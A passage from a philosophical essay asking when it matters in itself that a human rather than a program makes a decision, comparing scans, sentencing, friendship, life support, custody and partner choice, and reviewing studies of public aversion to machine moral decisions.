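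An invented example shows why a calculation may not settle that choice. Suppose we score each rule by adding the number of deaths a year to *w* times the gap in access between regions, so that a lower score is better:

| Rule | Deaths | Gap in access (percentage points) | Score if *w* = 0.4 | Score if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 112 | 118 |
| B | 110 | 10 | 114 | 116 |
| C | 115 | 30 | 127 | 133 |
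| A with one death fewer | 99 | 30 | 111 | 117 |

Rule C is worse than rule A whatever weight *w* we give to the gap. But A beats B if *w* is 0.4, and B beats A if it is 0.6. If both weights are reasonable, neither A nor B is best. Preventing one more death under A wouldn't settle the choice, because B would still win at 0.6. A program that used only the weight 0.5 would instead score A and B as equal, at 115 each, and a single death would then decide between them.

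Wang calls this failure to notice incommensurable options the *Identification Problem*, and suggests that a program might avoid it by using several reasonable sets of weights and recommending an option only if it scores best under all of them. Otherwise, the program would report that the choice was hard. Nobody has shown that this would work in practice, but if it did, the Identification Problem would no longer be a reason to involve a human.

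Wang's *Resolution Problem* would remain. A program could pick one of the options at random, but Wang doubts that it could deliberate until it preferred one, as people sometimes do by changing what they care about. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the student thinks it over and joins, he makes himself into someone who puts the fight first, which he wouldn't do by tossing a coin.

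The argument applies most clearly to programs that maximise a score. A language model can describe a choice as hard and still recommend an option. Wang replies that the model is only playing the part of someone who chooses, since it wants neither option for itself. That may be right about present models, but the structure of the choice doesn't establish what they are like inside. Wang also warns that an AI system that can revise its own objectives might adopt harmful ones. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, wants AI systems whose values change as they reflect.

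Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can't help us with hard choices the way it can with other big decisions. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, is more optimistic. He imagines someone torn between becoming a doctor and a philosopher. She may find a reason in a chatbot's answer, such as wanting to pursue truth whether or not it is useful, and adopt it as her own. But if she becomes a philosopher only because the chatbot recommended it, she has no reason of her own. Villiger's distinction seems right, and it would apply equally to advice from an uncle.

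Incommensurability therefore explains quite well why people should make some choices about their *own* lives. It explains less well why a judge should decide a sentence. If 14 months and 18 months are both eligible sentences, a judge who picks 18 may be expressing her character, but the burglar has to serve the extra four months. He could reasonably prefer a fixed rule, or even a lottery. Kozlovski thinks societies also face hard choices, such as whether to give priority to the worst off. This is a good reason for citizens to choose the rules together, but not for a judge to choose afresh in each case.

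Tasioulas says there is a case for giving humans the final decision in sentencing even if one answer is always correct, so his view doesn't depend on incommensurability. The hospital visit supports him. If your friend lives across the road from the hospital, has nothing to do on Thursday and knows that you are longing for company, visiting is plainly the best option, but you would still want her to decide to come.

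### What one person does to another by deciding

A relationship can't explain the difference on its own, because the people in all three cases have one. A radiologist has a duty of care to the patient whose scan he reads, and the two are usually fellow citizens. Even a mother can let a program work out her baby's dose of medicine.

A more promising explanation is that choosing is part of the good in some cases and not in others. The patient wanted to know whether she had cancer, and she can learn that from a program. But you wanted your friend to think of you and come. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes the related argument that, in choices that shape a whole life, an AI system can be accurate, fair and supervised and still weaken people's ability to make an important future their own.

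But this explanation comes close to repeating what we wanted to explain. Someone who asks why it matters that your friend decides to visit won't learn much from hearing that her decision is part of what makes the visit good. We also need to know why a person's decision is part of what makes some things good and not others.

A likely reason for the difference is that some decisions are ways of doing something to another person, such as blaming him, that requires an attitude towards him. Your friend shows that she cares about you by deciding to come. A court blames the burglar by deciding how severely to punish him. A radiologist who finds a tumour reports what is there, and the report is just as useful if he has no attitude towards the patient. This explanation depends on both the relationship and the choice, since it concerns what people in a relationship do to each other by choosing.

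This explanation works for sentencing only if punishment expresses blame, which not everyone accepts. Disagreement about what a sentence is may explain why people disagree about robot judges even when they agree about what robot judges could do.

### Five harder cases

A court may use a program to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss his trial. His liberty is at stake and the state has power over him, but the prediction itself resembles reading a scan because the court can check how accurate such predictions are, at least for the defendants it releases. The prediction does not settle whether the court should detain him.

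In liver allocation, it matters that people choose the rule and can defend it to the patients who lose out. Once people have chosen such a rule, patients have little reason to want a doctor to choose between them case by case. They might even fear it, because she could favour the patient she knows best.

Ending life support is more personal. Suppose a man in a permanent coma left no instructions, and a program trained on thirty years of his letters can predict what he would have wanted better than his daughter can. She should take the prediction very seriously, because his wishes matter more than hers. But it would be disturbing if the machines switched off automatically once the predicted probability that he would have wanted this reached 95 per cent, without anyone who loved him deciding to let him go. By making that decision, she does something for him that the program can't, even if she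 follows its prediction.

Child custody is the hardest to classify. When two parents are both fit to raise their daughter, a court deciding where she will live isn't blaming either of them, and the girl mainly needs a good home and a quick decision. She might be better off if a program decided in a week than if a judge took a year. But a father who is about to lose daily contact with her could reasonably want to put his case to someone who understands what that means. It would be best if the parents agreed, because then the people who love her would have made the choice.

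Nothing is lost if a program suggests possible partners to a man. But if it also decided whom he should marry, and he obeyed, his wife might doubt that he had chosen her. Arranged marriages suggest that commitment matters more than who introduces the couple. A woman whose parents picked her husband can still decide to commit to him.

The table compares the explanations. The last column gives the most plausible verdict on each case, and the last row lists the cases for which each explanation gives the wrong answer.

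| Decision | About values? | High stakes? | Public power? | Relationship | Choosing part of the good? | Several eligible answers? | Does it matter in itself that a person decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a scan | No | Yes | No | Doctor and patient | No | No | No |
| Sentencing a burglar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fellow citizens | Yes, if sentencing is blaming | Yes | Probably |
| Visiting a friend | Yes | No | No | Friends | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
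| Predicting flight risk | No | Yes | Yes | Fellow citizens | No | No | No |
| Allocating a liver | Yes | Yes | Often | Fellow citizens | For the rule, if citizens should choose it together | Yes | For the rule, not for each patient |
| Ending life support | Partly | Yes | Not usually | Parent and child | Partly | Often | Yes |
| Awarding custody | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fellow citizens | Only if the parents choose | Often | Unclear |
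| Choosing a partner | Yes | Yes | No | Future partners | Yes | Often | Yes |
| *Where the explanation fails* | Individual livers | Scans, visits, flight risk, individual livers | Visits, flight risk, individual livers, life support, partners | Scans, flight risk, individual livers | No clear failure | Obvious visits, individual livers | |

The explanation based on choosing fits the three cases best, but partly because it is the most flexible. Anyone who is sure that a human should award custody could claim that a parent wants a person's judgement as well as a result. To keep the explanation from fitting every case, we have to say what the person does by deciding, and why a machine that reached the same result wouldn't have done it.

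### Which person has to decide

Perhaps a diagnosis needs only a competent agent, which could be a machine, while a criminal sentence needs a fellow citizen and a friendship needs one particular person. This would explain why patients rarely mind which radiologist reads a scan, and why Kia would be just as disappointed by an apology from a hired writer as by one from ChatGPT. It would also imply that we are wrong to ask simply for a *human*, since just any human would not do in any of the three cases.

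The problem with the proposal is its appeal to fellow citizenship. Suppose a man in Brazil defrauds pensioners in Leeds over the internet, and Brazil extradites him to England for trial. He has never lived under English law, and the judge isn't his fellow citizen. He would still have as much reason as a local burglar to object if a program sentenced him. A defender of the proposal could say that he entered into a relationship with the English public by defrauding some of its members, but that stretches the idea of citizenship a long way.

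He and the burglar can both reasonably ask to be sentenced by someone who can grasp what prison will do to them, blame them for what they did, and answer for the sentence. Sharing a political community with that person may make the sentence more legitimate, as Tasioulas's two levels of reciprocity suggest, but it doesn't seem essential. So the demand for a human in sentencing was about right, at least while only humans can do these things.

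One particular person isn't always required either. If the man in the coma has no family, a doctor or a court-appointed guardian will have to decide, and a conscientious guardian can give him some of what a daughter would have given. Nobody can stand in for your friend in the same way. A volunteer who visits lonely patients may cheer you up enormously, but that doesn't replace a visit from your friend.

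### A taste for humans, or a moral requirement

The economist Daniel Susskind, Richard's son, asks what work would be left for people if machines could do all of it better. He gives two reasons people might still want a human. They may simply prefer human work, as with hand-brewed coffee. People also still like to watch humans play chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. In other cases, such as sentencing, people think that a human *ought* to do the task.

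Whether people merely prefer a human decision-maker or have a moral claim to one affects what institutions should do. A health service can weigh patients' wishes against the cost if some of them simply prefer a human radiologist. But if defendants have a moral claim to a human judge, a court can't deny them one on the grounds that most people no longer care.

Susskind expects our tastes to give way if machines become good enough, and thinks we might even develop a taste for their work. Moral requirements may last longer, but he thinks only those that ignore results altogether are safe. If results count at all, he argues, machines must eventually become so good that their results outweigh everything else.

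That doesn't follow, because the possible improvement may have a limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 burglars, even a perfect program would save an average of only 21.9 days in prison per burglar. Someone who thought a human judge was worth an extra month in prison could take results fully into account and still never have reason to switch to the program. Susskind's argument works better in medicine, where many diseases still have no cure and machines might bring far larger gains.

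The hospital visit fits neither of his categories well. Your friend has no duty to visit, so you aren't claiming that she *ought* to have decided to come. But your wish isn't much like a taste for hand-brewed coffee. Coffee from a machine is still coffee, but if you wanted her to think of you, a visit that a program arranged without her may not give you that.

### What public attitudes prove

Experiments have found that many people dislike machines making moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked roughly 240 people in the United States and Canada to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human driver or a computer program to make life-and-death decisions in a car. The average rating was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program. Other studies in the series found a similar aversion to machines making parole, medical and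 military decisions.

Bigman and Gray also told some participants that the decision had turned out well, and they still preferred a human. This comes closer than most surveys to comparing humans and machines with equal outcomes, but participants could still have thought the machine was lucky rather than reliable. Participants' belief that machines can't fully think or feel partly explained the aversion statistically, but describing a machine as more able to feel didn't reduce it. People objected less if the machine only gave advice, or if the researchers made its greater expertise very obvious.

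*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with over 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more with tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data, than with ones that seemed subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner. In one experiment, people clicked on advertisements for financial advice about equally often whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm, but they clicked on advertisements for dating advice less often when it came from an algorithm. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (2020) reports that trust also depends on whether shoppers are thinking about a product's practical uses or about how it looks, tastes or feels.

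These results may support the contrast between facts and values less than they seem to. Castelo and colleagues made people trust an algorithm more with dating simply by telling them that numbers help in finding a partner. The participants had apparently doubted that the algorithm would work. If they had thought that choosing a partner themselves was part of what makes a relationship good, hearing that numbers help should have made less difference.

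Later studies mostly support the general finding, but people do not object to machines in every case. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports several studies in which people were reluctant to let algorithms make decisions that affected somebody else, including Niszczota and Kaszás's study of financial decisions. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) compared nearly 6,000 Americans' reactions to the same acts by humans and by machines. People judged machines more harshly when someone got physically hurt, but humans more harshly when the act was unfair. They also preferred machines to humans for airport surveillance.

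Some of the findings are also fragile. In one well-known experiment, a runaway train was about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a robot could divert it so that it killed only one. People blamed the repairman more for diverting the train and the robot more for leaving it alone. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference, which could have been due to chance. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that Komatsu and colleagues found no difference between humans and robots in a similar comparison.

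Even if all the findings were solid, they wouldn't match the best explanation of the three cases. People seem to judge largely by the stakes. Castelo and colleagues found them less willing to trust algorithms when mistakes would be more serious. *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics* surveyed future engineers and found that about 40 per cent had moral objections to some robotics or AI technology. Those who explained their objections often mentioned autonomous systems in war, criminal justice and healthcare together. A moral theory under which machines may read scans but not pass sentence would separate healthcare from criminal justice, though many of these respondents object to both together.

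This is not enough to refute such a theory. Hidalgo and colleagues say that how people judge machines is no guide to how they should judge them. Someone's rating may express a moral belief, a doubt about reliability or simple unfamiliarity, and we can't tell which from a score of 1 to 5. The reasons people give are more useful because we can examine them. One participant in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* wrote that individuals who can't be held accountable shouldn't make moral decisions. We can ask, for example, whether it would be enough to hold a minister accountable instead.

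Philosophers can't ignore public attitudes completely, though, because their own arguments often start from intuitions. Tasioulas expected his readers to share his reaction to the robot judge. If most people didn't share it, he would need to explain why they were wrong. The experiments suggest that many do, but they also give reason to suspect that the reaction is partly a worry about results.

How much people's attitudes matter also depends on the case. Even if most people came to like robot judges, a burglar who wanted a human judge could still be right that the court had wronged him. A patient who wants a human to read her scan gives her doctors some reason to offer one. Between friends, attitudes come much closer to settling whether it matters that a human decides. If you and your friend would both be just as happy for a program to decide when she visits, it is hard to say what either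 of you has lost.
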